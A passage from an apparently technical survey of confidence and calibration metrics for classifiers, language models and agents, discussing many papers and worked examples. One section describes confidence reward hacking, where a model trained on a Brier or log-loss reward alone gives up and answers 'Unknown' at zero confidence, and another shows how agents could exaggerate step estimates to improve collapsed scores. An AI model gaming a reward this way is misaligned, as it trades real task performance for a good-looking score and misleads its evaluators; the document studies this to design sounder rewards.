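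Something similar happens with scores that start out between 0 and 1. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared several confidence scores for one language model's answers. They had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, giving it 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It correctly answered 63.0% of its test questions, which came from HotpotQA and required combining facts from several paragraphs. The last row of the table is our calculation for a constant score.

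| Confidence score | AUROC_f | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Second model trained to predict correctness | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Constant 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 |

The probability the model assigns to the words of its answer ranks the answers best in the table, but its Brier score is far worse than that of a constant. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually commits to an answer while it reasons, so it then writes that answer with high probability whether or not it is right. This score is the probability that the model produces certain words, not that the answer is correct. Someone choosing by the Brier score would discard it, although a suitable recalibration might make it the best on both ranking and Brier score.

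### Recalibrating first and scoring afterwards

Instead of choosing a formula by hand, an analyst can learn one from data.

1. Freeze the classifier and the confidence function.
2. Run both on held-out data, and record each raw score and whether the prediction was right.
3. Fit a recalibration map that turns the raw score into a probability of being right.
4. Apply the map to a separate test set and calculate the correctness version of the Brier score or the NLL.

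Platt scaling and isotonic regression are two common maps. John Platt published his method in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers that output raw numbers instead of probabilities. It fits an S-shaped curve,

probability of being right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a·g(x) + b))

and chooses a and b to minimise the NLL on the held-out data. Isotonic regression chooses the function with the lowest squared error among all functions that never fall as the score rises. Platt scaling has only two numbers to learn, so it works with little data, but the S shape may not suit the score. Isotonic regression can follow any rising shape, but it needs more data and gives many predictions the same value.

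Platt scaling also requires checking that a is positive. A negative a reverses the order, so a score whose raw values rank examples backwards could still get a low loss.

On score C, the least confident prediction is wrong, and isotonic regression gives it 0. It gives 8/9, or 0.889, to the other nine. The most confident prediction is also wrong, but the fitted function can't decrease, so it averages that error with the eight right predictions below it. On score D, isotonic regression gives 1 to the four most confident predictions and 4/6, or 0.667, to the other six.

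| Score | AURC of the raw score | Brier score after isotonic regression | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.303 | 0.089 | 0.160 |
| D | 0.149 | 0.133 | 0.160 |

D is better by AURC, and C is better by the Brier score after isotonic regression. AURC penalises C heavily for ranking an error first. The isotonic map pools that error with eight correct predictions, so C loses little for it, and C gains a lot from ranking its other error last, where the map gives it a confidence of 0. C also has the lower NLL after the same fit, at 0.314 against 0.382.

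Platt scaling gives a third result, in which C and D do no better than score A. With the evenly spaced raw scores from 10 to 1, the errors in both C and D have an average score of 5.5, as do the correct predictions, so the best S-shaped curve is flat at 0.8. A recalibrated loss therefore depends on both the score and the map. A paper that reports one should name the map and use the same kind of map, fitted on the same data, for every score it compares. This includes softmax, even though its values are already probabilities.

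All these fits were tested on the same ten predictions used to fit them, which makes both scores look better than they should. There are 45 ways to order eight right predictions and two wrong ones. The Brier score after an isotonic fit, averaged over all 45, is 0.126, slightly better than D's 0.133. A random order contains no information, so its Brier score on new data could not be expected to beat the constant's 0.160. The in-sample score can never be worse than 0.160, because isotonic regression can always choose a constant. On new data, C's map carries the same risk as B's, because it gives the lowest score a probability of exactly 0.

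### Calibrating other scores in FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues tried the first part of this procedure on their benchmark. They applied Platt scaling to every confidence function whose values can fall outside 0 to 1, such as the largest logit and the Mahalanobis distance, and left softmax unchanged. They then measured ECE, with these results for CIFAR-100.

| Test data | Softmax, convolutional | Largest logit, convolutional | Softmax, transformer | Mahalanobis, transformer |
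|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Corrupted images | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Unseen subtypes | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New classes, SVHN | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that scores other than softmax offer competitive calibration and that users could interpret them directly. The first conclusion holds in the limited sense that a logit or a distance can be turned into a reasonably calibrated probability, which nobody had tested so broadly before. But the table doesn't show that either is better calibrated than softmax, because softmax had no calibration map. They themselves warn that the comparison is not fair.

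The very low values for unseen subtypes need particular caution. That test used a separately trained classifier, and the paper lists no validation images for it, so the map may have been fitted on the test images. That would explain an ECE of 0.02 on data where softmax has 0.27.

The second conclusion, about users, is too optimistic for unfamiliar data. The average gap between the rescaled Mahalanobis distance and accuracy was 0.55 when house numbers from SVHN were mixed into the test set, so a user who took those values literally would be badly misled.

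ECE also doesn't measure ranking. On ordinary images, the Mahalanobis distance has a better (lower) ECE than softmax but a worse AUROC_f, at 83.0% compared with 90.3%. A proper loss would have reflected both differences. Jaeger and colleagues say that they could not test how proper losses would rank the confidence functions, because those losses apply only to class probabilities. Yet their Platt-scaled scores were already estimates of the probability of being right. If they had also fitted a map for softmax, they could have compared all the confidence functions with the correctness version of the Brier score.

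### The system that is always wrong

The correctness version has another weakness, which recalibration can't remove. It scores confidence against whether the system's own answer is right, and the system chooses that answer. If a system answers every question with "unknown" and reports a confidence of 0, it is always wrong, so its Brier score and NLL are both 0, the best possible values. Score A's classifier gets eight out of ten answers right but has a worse Brier score of 0.160.

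Strict propriety guarantees only that honest confidence minimizes the expected loss for a given answer. With honest confidence, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q), where q is the chance of being right. This is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and 0 when q is 0, so a system that can change its answers can lower its expected loss by replacing uncertain answers with ones that are certainly wrong.

The class version doesn't have this weakness, because a classifier can only get a low loss by giving a high probability to the true class. Comparing confidence scores on a frozen classifier is also safe, because the answers are the same for every score. The problem arises when an evaluator compares systems that give different answers, and especially when a developer trains a model on the loss.

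*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model's stated confidence with a reward that depends on both the confidence and whether the answer is right. High confidence brings a large reward for a right answer and a large penalty for a wrong one, and a wrong answer earns the most when confidence is low. The optimal policy under this reward is perfectly calibrated, but a policy that always answers wrongly with zero confidence is also perfectly calibrated.

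*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a danger in practice. Tan and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, to answer questions and state its confidence. When the reward was only the negative Brier score or the negative NLL, accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on all four datasets. Tan and colleagues call this behaviour confidence reward hacking, and it can end with the model replying "Unknown" at a confidence of 0. With a reward for correctness alone, the same model solved 95% of the easy problems in one mathematics dataset and 32% of the hard ones.

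### Rewarding accuracy as well

Damani and colleagues add a reward for being right:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − Brier score

If the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right, p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) has a reward of the same form and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

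The size of the correctness term matters. The table gives the expected reward for honest confidence under three reward functions. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 always earns 0.

| Chance of being right | Correctness − Brier | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness − NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

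Doubling the Brier term makes it better to give up whenever the chance of being right is below 0.5, and with the NLL the threshold is about 0.65. Tan and colleagues prove a simple test for rewards based on a proper loss: at a confidence close to 0, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The single Brier term passes because both earn 0. The doubled term fails because a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0. The NLL also fails, because its penalty for a right answer grows without bound as confidence approaches 0. Giving the NLL less weight and keeping confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 can make it safe.

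Their experimental results mostly agreed with the theory. The table shows accuracy in percent on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some source paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness − Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness − NLL | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

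The doubled Brier term lowered the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up on questions it was least likely to answer correctly. The same reward did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. One reward that mixes features of the Brier score and the NLL passes the test, but it still lowered accuracy on the second mathematics set by 13 to 20 percentage points. The theory describes which behaviour the reward favours, but training may not produce that behaviour.

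In Damani and colleagues' experiment on HotpotQA, adding the Brier term lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. With their model trained on mathematics, however, an evaluator who looked only at the Brier score would have picked the less accurate of two versions. They first showed one version some worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. On unfamiliar kinds of question, this version had a better Brier score than the version without examples (0.24 against 0.28) but lower accuracy (43.8% against 50.9%).

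Reporting accuracy beside the loss exposes such cases. An evaluator who wants a single number can average the reward, which gives accuracy minus the Brier score. Score A's classifier then gets 0.64, and the system that is always wrong gets 0.

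## Confidence metrics for language models and agents

A language model that answers in free text has no fixed list of classes, so the class versions of the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score don't apply to it. The failure label still exists, but a person or a program has to judge whether each answer is right. Agents are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. They add another difficulty, because the outcome of a run may not be known until long after the first confidence estimate.

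Multiple-choice tests avoid these problems. The model picks A, B, C or D, and a softmax over the logits of the four letters gives ordinary class probabilities. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog et al., 2026) compares the maximum softmax probability with a small probe that tracks how the model's internal representation changes from layer to layer. The probe had the lower AURC in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. In the most extreme case, its AURC was 0.287, compared with 0.505 for softmax. Softmax is easier to beat here than on images, although the probe had the advantage of training on labelled errors from the same dataset.

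### Three sources of confidence

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign each token a probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, and it shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of ten tokens gets 0.35 and one of thirty gets 0.04. Averaging over the tokens removes most of this effect, but the result is still not the probability that the answer is correct.

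The second source is agreement. A program sends the model the same question several times and counts how many of the answers match in meaning, since "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" are the same answer. The third source is a percentage that the model outputs when prompted for the probability that its answer is right.

| Source | AUROC_f, AURC and AUGRC | ECE and Brier score on correctness | Practical limits |
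|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | apply | only after recalibration | many providers don't release them |
| Agreement between samples | apply, with many ties | apply to the share of matching answers | every extra sample costs a full run |
| Stated percentage | apply, with many ties | apply directly | no theory says why it should be accurate |

The share of matching answers lies between 0 and 1, so an analyst can calculate its ECE, but a model that repeats the same mistake every time will get a share of 1. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method's practical limits become much more serious for agents. Generating one short answer ten times takes little compute, but repeating a fifty-step run ten times usually takes a lot.

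### When the grader is wrong

The three main ways to grade free-form answers are counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer, comparing numerical representations of the two texts, and using another language model as a judge. All three make mistakes, so the failure labels they produce are estimates.

Mistakes unrelated to the confidence score pull AUROC_f towards 0.5. If *a* is the share of answers graded right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong, then on average

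measured AUROC_f = 0.5 + (true AUROC_f − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the grader misjudges a random 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The grader then marks 740 answers as right, of which 20 are actually wrong, and 260 as wrong, of which 80 are actually right. A confidence score with a true AUROC_f of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC_f of 0.70. The drop is this large because right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so misjudged right answers make up almost a third of the answers marked wrong.

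*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) describes AUROC under such random mistakes as noisy but unbiased, though it notes that AUROC can fall towards 0.5. The formula shows that these mistakes preserve the order of the methods on average but can change their AUROC values. Two papers with different graders can therefore report different AUROC_f values for equally good scores.

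Grading mistakes that are related to the score do more harm, because they can change the order. For example, if there are 50 short and 50 long answers, with 40 right in each group, a score that prefers short answers has a true AUROC_f of 0.5. If the grader rejects half of the right long answers, it marks 40 short and 20 long answers as right, and 10 short and 30 long ones as wrong. The same useless score then gets an AUROC_f of 0.71.

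Santilli and colleagues found this effect in real evaluations. They tested eight confidence methods with seven graders, four models and four datasets, and the ranking of the methods depended on the grader. A common grader based on word overlap was biased towards short answers, as is the product of the token probabilities. Answer length alone did about as well as serious methods under most graders based on overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model judged the answers. On 450 answers that four people each checked, the language-model judges agreed with the human verdicts more closely than the other graders did.

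Santilli and colleagues recommend such judges but warn that errors may again be related if the same model supplies both the verdict and the confidence score. An evaluator can guard against the length problem by including answer length among the scores being compared. If length does well, the grader needs checking before anyone trusts the other results.

### Ranking and calibration in recent models

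In 2023, Xiong and colleagues separated calibration from failure prediction when evaluating stated confidence. Later papers have kept the distinction. *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) report AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score, because a low ECE doesn't show that a model can identify its errors.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports both metrics for the same four models. It compares the models' stated confidence with a second measure that it calls calibrated confidence.

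| Measure | ECE, range over four models | AUROC_f, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.16 to 0.27 | 0.53 to 0.60 |
| Calibrated confidence | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.63 to 0.75 |

Stated confidence is worse on both ECE and AUROC_f, but only the ECE gap is easy to close. A strictly increasing recalibration map could bring its ECE close to 0 but would leave its AUROC_f at 0.60 or less. The paper therefore treats the gap in AUROC as the real difference between the two confidence measures. Stated confidence did help predict which questions the models would decline to answer, which is a different label from whether their answers were right.

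ECE can hide differences between confidence signals. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three signals with ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, which were not statistically distinguishable. But the signal based on behavioural consensus had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The three signals covered partly different questions, which may explain some of that advantage.

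### Agents that predict their own success

For an agent, the failure label usually records whether the whole task failed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) tests whether agents can predict this. It uses 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changing, on average, 107 lines across about four files in a real code repository. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%. A second agent, built on the same model, then estimated the first agent's probability of success.

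The estimating agent gave these estimates before, during and after the run. Before the run, it saw only the task and the repository, and could not execute code. During the run, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. After the run, it reviewed the finished change. In another version of the review, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving a number.

All three models were far too confident in the ordinary review. Gemini 3 Pro predicted an average success rate of 77% but achieved 22%. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61%.

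| Model | Time of estimate | AUROC_f | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | before | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | after | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | after, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | before | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | after | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | after, looking for bugs | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | before | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
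| Claude Opus 4.5 | after | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | after, looking for bugs | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Every Brier score in the table is worse than the score from using the model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task. That constant estimate would score 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody knows the success rate exactly in advance, but even a rough guess from earlier tasks would have been better than the agents' own estimates.

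The ranking results are less certain. Estimates made before the run separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review did for all three models, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change raises the reviewer's confidence. But with only 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex is 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so the difference could be chance.

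Looking for bugs gave the best ECE for every model, but for different reasons. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates about as much on successes (0.11) as on failures (0.12), which corrected the general optimism but didn't help identify the bad changes. With the other two models, the estimates fell more on failures and AUROC_f rose, though neither difference was statistically significant.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, Platt scaling of the ordinary review estimates reduced ECE to 0.01, far below the 0.30 from looking for bugs. The 0.01 is probably too low, because chance alone would normally produce a larger ECE in a new sample of 100 tasks. This suggests that the researchers fitted the scaling on the same tasks they used to measure ECE. Even so, recalibration can correct most of the optimism, but it would leave AUROC_f at about 0.58.

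Claude Opus 4.5's estimates during the run became better calibrated but worse at ranking. Between 25% and 75% of its steps, the average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, and ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21. AUROC_f fell from 0.62 to 0.52 because the estimates dropped for successful and failing runs alike. Someone looking only at ECE would have wrongly concluded that the agent was learning how the run was going. Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC_f rose from 0.49 to 0.64 over the same period, but its ECE was still 0.54 at the end.

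Other tests of agents have found similarly weak rankings. Oh and colleagues tested token probabilities and stated confidence on Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. Across two models and two kinds of task, AUROC_f ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, and no source of confidence was always best. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that recalibrated token probabilities were the worst of the methods it compared at separating successes from failures. Methods that read the model's internal representations had the best AUROC and the best Brier score in all nine of its settings, so either metric would have led to the same choice of method type.

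### The chance of success at each step

A single number at the end of a run comes too late to prevent anything. An operator who wants to stop a failing agent, or hand its task to a person, needs an estimate at every step. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define the right value for that estimate as

q_t = P(Y = 1 | H_t)

Here Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and H_t is everything that has happened up to step t. One could measure q_t by restarting the same agent many times from that point and counting how often it succeeds. q_t can rise after a useful search and fall after a mistake.

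The chance that an agent's whole task succeeds differs from the chance that its current step is right. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the task succeeds only if all ten are. If errors occur independently, the chance of success is about 60%. If they always occur together, it is 95%. The agent's confidence in each step can be perfectly calibrated in both cases. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove the same point and propose measuring ECE at several checkpoints along the run. Across four models, an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and pooling the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared late in the run.

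The usual metrics first reduce a run's estimates to one number, such as the last, the average or the lowest. Raghu and colleagues show why none of these metrics strictly elicits q_t, meaning that reporting q_t at every step is not the only way to get the best expected result.

AUROC uses only the order of the collapsed numbers, so it can't detect overconfidence.

Trajectory ECE is ECE calculated after the confidence for each trajectory has been collapsed to one number. It has the same weakness as ordinary ECE, because an agent can get a perfect score of 0 by reporting its average success rate for every task.

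The Brier score is strictly proper for a single probability, but when several estimates are combined into one number, it measures the accuracy of that number, not of the individual estimates. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 at the first step, then becomes 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability.

| Collapsed number | Expected Brier score with true reports | Alternative reports | Expected Brier score with the alternative |
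|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.21 | anything at the first step | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.9 instead of 0.7, or 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Lowest | 0.23 | 1 at the first step | 0.21 |

Scoring only the last estimate ignores the earlier ones. Scoring the average or the lowest estimate lets an agent get a better score by exaggerating. For instance, if its true estimates are 0.5 and then 0.7, they average 0.6, so it has to report 0.9 the second time to bring the average up to 0.7.

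### The Trajectory Proper Score

Raghu and colleagues propose scoring every estimate against the final outcome and adding up the results:

TPS = w₁ · S(F₁, Y) + w₂ · S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T · S(F_T, Y)

F_t is the estimate at step t, T is the number of steps, and S is a strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event, with its sign set so that higher is better. The logarithmic version uses ln F_t after a success and ln(1 − F_t) after a failure. The weights are positive, and by default they give the early steps more influence:

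w_t = 2(T − t + 1) ÷ (T(T + 1))

In a run of three steps, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If an agent reports 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and the task fails, the logarithmic TPS is −1.49. Scoring only the last estimate would give −0.22, because the high early estimates would not count.

Given the history at step t, the expected score for that step is highest only when F_t equals q_t. All the weights are positive, so the expected total is highest only when this holds at every step, even if the steps depend on one another. The proof assumes that the evaluator chooses the weights independently of the run's outcome, each estimate uses only what was known at that step, the agent's behaviour stays the same, and the outcome is observed.

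The default weights break the first of these conditions when runs differ in length. Suppose a task has a 50% chance of success at the first step, and successful runs take two steps while failing ones take four. The first estimate has a weight of 0.67 in a successful run and 0.4 in a failing one, so reporting 0.625 gives a better expected score than reporting the true 0.5. Raghu and colleagues restrict their theorem to a fixed length, but in their experiments they calculate the weights separately for each run. Weights that depend only on the step number would avoid the problem.

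The main experiment used Gemma 4 31B, an open model, on 201 completed runs of Tau2-Bench, of which 44.3% succeeded. Its stated confidence was almost always 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Platt scaling, fitted on one half of the runs and applied to the other, mapped these values to about 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47.

| Confidence | AUROC_f | AURC | Trajectory ECE | Trajectory Brier | TPS, logarithmic | TPS, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
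| Stated, raw | 0.623 | 0.479 | 0.537 | 0.532 | −6.351 | −0.543 |
| Stated, recalibrated | 0.611 | 0.490 | 0.082 | 0.240 | −0.679 | −0.243 |
| Constant 0.443 | 0.500 | 0.557 | 0 | 0.247 | −0.687 | −0.247 |

Recalibration lowered AUROC_f only slightly, because each half of the runs got its own map. The logarithmic TPS improved by 5.67, or 43 times its standard error. To rule out an effect specific to Platt scaling, the researchers kept the ranking fixed and distorted the estimates in several other ways. The ranking metrics did not change, while TPS again varied by 5.7.

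The size of that improvement depends on the arbitrary cap that keeps the logarithmic score finite. The researchers capped estimates at 0.999999, which limits the penalty to 13.8. A cap at 0.999 would have halved that maximum penalty. The Brier version of TPS needs no cap and also improved clearly, by 0.30.

The table also weakens part of the argument for a new metric. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, by the same authors, warns that confidence can look acceptable under standard metrics, including trajectory ECE and trajectory Brier, when it is badly scaled. But the trajectory ECE in the table is 0.537, which does not look acceptable, and the trajectory Brier score improves almost exactly as much as the Brier version of TPS. The experiment shows that AUROC misses bad scaling. The evidence that TPS detects something the collapsed Brier score misses still comes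 from constructed examples, such as the two-step one.

Raghu and colleagues raise a separate problem with runs that end without an outcome. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the researchers excluded 192 runs that ended in malformed output. Of the rest, 163 finished and 145 reached the limit of 30 steps. Scoring only the finished runs leaves out those 145, which were three times as long. A simple version of TPS treats unfinished runs as failures. To test this assumption, the researchers restarted 87 unfinished runs from HotpotQA up to ten times each. On average, 24% of the continuations succeeded, although about two thirds of the runs never succeeded in any continuation. If the deployed agent will have the same step limit, however, an unfinished run is a failure, and the quantity to predict is the chance of success within the limit.

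### Uses that need only a ranking

Raghu and colleagues recommend TPS as the primary score for agents, with AUROC and AURC as additional diagnostics. This suits an operator who acts on the probability itself. If finishing a task would cost another 40 and success is worth 100, continuing is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 40%. The operator would therefore continue if relying on the stated 0.90, but stop if relying on the recalibrated 0.33.

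Many uses of agent confidence are simpler and depend only on how it ranks steps or tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures the success rate among the 10% or 25% of steps with the highest confidence, and the success rate when the agent attempts only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence in the early steps. For such uses, choosing a confidence score by TPS would have led to the wrong choice on Tau2-Bench. TPS scores the constant far above the raw stated confidence, but the constant can't rank runs because it is the same for all of them. Accepting runs in order of raw confidence gives an average error rate of 47.9% over all levels of coverage, against 55.7% with the constant.

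The same conflict appears on HotpotQA between two usable scores, one based on the entropy of the token probabilities and the other a recalibrated stated confidence.

| Score on HotpotQA | AUROC_f | AURC | TPS, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, raw | 0.596 | 0.346 | −1.048 |
| Token entropy, recalibrated | 0.596 | 0.346 | −0.671 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.544 | 0.385 | −0.677 |

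The recalibrated stated confidence gets a better TPS than the raw entropy, even though the entropy ranks the runs better. When both are recalibrated, the entropy does better on all three metrics, though only slightly on TPS. An evaluator who uses TPS to choose between sources of confidence should therefore first recalibrate them all in the same way. Someone who only needs to filter runs can use AURC directly.

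Ranking takes more care with agents than with single answers. Suppose an operator has twenty agents running, at different steps, and one free reviewer, who should check the run most likely to fail. To test whether confidence scores can identify that run, the operator would have to calculate AUROC on estimates pooled from all steps, with each run's final outcome as the label. An AUROC based on a single number per run isn't enough, because it never compares step 3 of one run with step 20 of another. An agent whose confidence falls in every run, as Claude Opus 4.5's mostly did, could do badly on the pooled test even if it ranked the runs well at each step.

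## Choosing the metric from the task

Jaeger and colleagues chart the common metrics by research field and by whether they depend on accuracy, ranking or calibration. The table below builds on their chart and adds the label each metric uses. "Yes" under accuracy, ranking or calibration means the metric changes when that property improves and the other two stay the same.

| Metric | Task | Label | Accuracy | Ranking | Calibration | Accepts any confidence function? |
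|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | classification | class | yes | no | no | doesn't use one |
| Class AUROC, class average precision | classification | one class against the rest | indirectly | orders inputs by class, not by correctness | no | no, needs a score for each class |
| AUROC_f | misclassification detection | failure | no | yes | no | yes |
| Failure average precision | misclassification detection | failure | yes, through the error rate | yes, mostly at one end of the list | no | yes |
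| Outlier AUROC | out-of-distribution detection | outlier | no | inliers above outliers | no | yes |
| Risk at fixed coverage | selective classification, known threshold | failure | yes | yes, at that threshold | no | yes |
| AURC | selective classification, all thresholds | failure | yes | yes, mostly among the most confident | no | yes |
| Excess AURC | selective classification, all thresholds | failure | yes, unless the ranking is perfect | yes, mostly among the most confident | no | yes |
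| AUGRC | selective classification, all thresholds | failure | yes | yes, as in AUROC_f | no | yes |
| ECE | calibration | failure | no | no | yes | no, needs a probability of being right |
| NLL, class version | predictive uncertainty | class | yes | through resolution | yes | no, needs class probabilities |
| Brier score, class version | predictive uncertainty | class | yes | through resolution | yes | no, needs class probabilities |
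| NLL or Brier score, correctness version | predictive uncertainty | failure | yes, but also low when accuracy is near 0 | through resolution | yes | only after recalibration |

The row for excess AURC differs from the account of Jaeger and colleagues, who describe it as a pure ranking metric. Traub and colleagues cite later work showing that it still depends on accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues also describe the NLL and the Brier score as measuring ranking, but "resolution" is a more exact term.

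### Five questions to ask in order

1. What event should a low score warn of? For a wrong prediction, use the failure label, and for an unfamiliar input, the outlier label. If users will read the probabilities of several classes, test those against the class labels.
2. Is the classifier fixed? If all the methods score the same predictions, their accuracy is the same, and a pure ranking metric is enough. If a method changes the predictions, the metric must also count the errors it adds or prevents, as AUGRC and AURC do.
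3. Is the threshold known? A fixed review capacity or risk limit picks out one point on the risk-coverage curve. If only a likely range of coverage is known, use the area over that range. Otherwise use the whole area.
4. Will anyone use the number itself? If a system only compares the score with a threshold set on validation data, calibration metrics are unnecessary.
5. Is the score a probability of being right? This matters only if someone will use the number. If it isn't one, fit a recalibration map on held-out data and evaluate the map's output.

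With a frozen classifier, AUGRC always ranks the methods in the same order as AUROC_f, so there is no need to report both. AURC can rank them differently.

### Five common cases

| Case | Main metric | Supporting metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing scores on a frozen classifier | AUROC_f | errors accepted at several levels of coverage |
| Comparing training methods | AUGRC | accuracy, AUROC_f, spread over training runs |
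| Referral with fixed staff capacity | selective risk at the coverage the staff can support | accepted errors by type, actual number of referrals |
| Novelty alarm | outlier AUROC | share of outliers caught at a tolerable false-alarm rate, for each kind of outlier |
| Probability shown to a clinician | Brier score | ECE, AUROC_f, accuracy |

When someone compares confidence scores on a frozen classifier, the error counts show where in the ranking one score does better than another. Two scores can differ clearly in AUROC_f and still result in the same number of errors among the accepted predictions at the coverage a user cares about.

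A comparison of training methods should keep the network architecture and the rest of the training the same, as Jaeger and colleagues do with few exceptions. It also needs several training runs per method. Jaeger and colleagues used five on most datasets but ten for the convolutional network on tissue slides, where results varied a lot. Accuracy and AUROC_f show whether a lower AUGRC comes from fewer errors or better detection of them.

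For referral, the staff's capacity fixes the coverage. A clinic that can review 20% of its cases should compare systems at a coverage of 0.8. But a fixed threshold won't refer exactly 20% every day. With 100 cases a day and an average referral rate of 20%, the system will refer more than 25 cases on about one day in eleven. If results can wait until the evening, the clinic can avoid this by ranking the day's cases by confidence and reviewing the lowest 20.

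A novelty alarm may have to detect very rare events, so most of its alarms can be false. If ten of a wildlife survey's 10,000 pictures show a new species, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest gives nine real alarms and about 500 false ones. AUROC is suitable for choosing between detectors, but the survey's staff also need to know how many false alarms to expect.

The clinician's case is one of the few that need both calibration and resolution, which the Brier score combines. Scoring confidence in the correctness of the top diagnosis is enough if the screen shows only that diagnosis, but scoring the probabilities of all the diagnoses is better if it shows several. ECE is a useful supplement because it gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points. Accuracy belongs in the report whenever the systems give different diagnoses, since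 a system that is always wrong and reports zero confidence can get a perfect Brier score on correctness.

### What the ShiftGuard numbers measure

*ShiftGuard* is an example of the frozen-classifier case. Gogulapati tested five scores on a network that made 708 errors on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The scores were softmax confidence, entropy, a feature distance, and the outputs of two logistic regressions, one combining softmax with entropy and the other combining all three signals. The table leaves out entropy and the two-signal regression because they performed almost the same as softmax.

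| Measure | Softmax | Distance | All three signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC_f | 0.923 | 0.822 | 0.881 |
| Errors accepted at 50% coverage | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| Errors accepted at 80% coverage | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| Errors accepted at 90% coverage | 283 | 461 | 286 |
| Certified coverage at 5% risk, 250 held-out images | 70.8% | none | none |
| Certified coverage at 5% risk, 1,000 held-out images | 84.8% | 62.0% | 80.6% |

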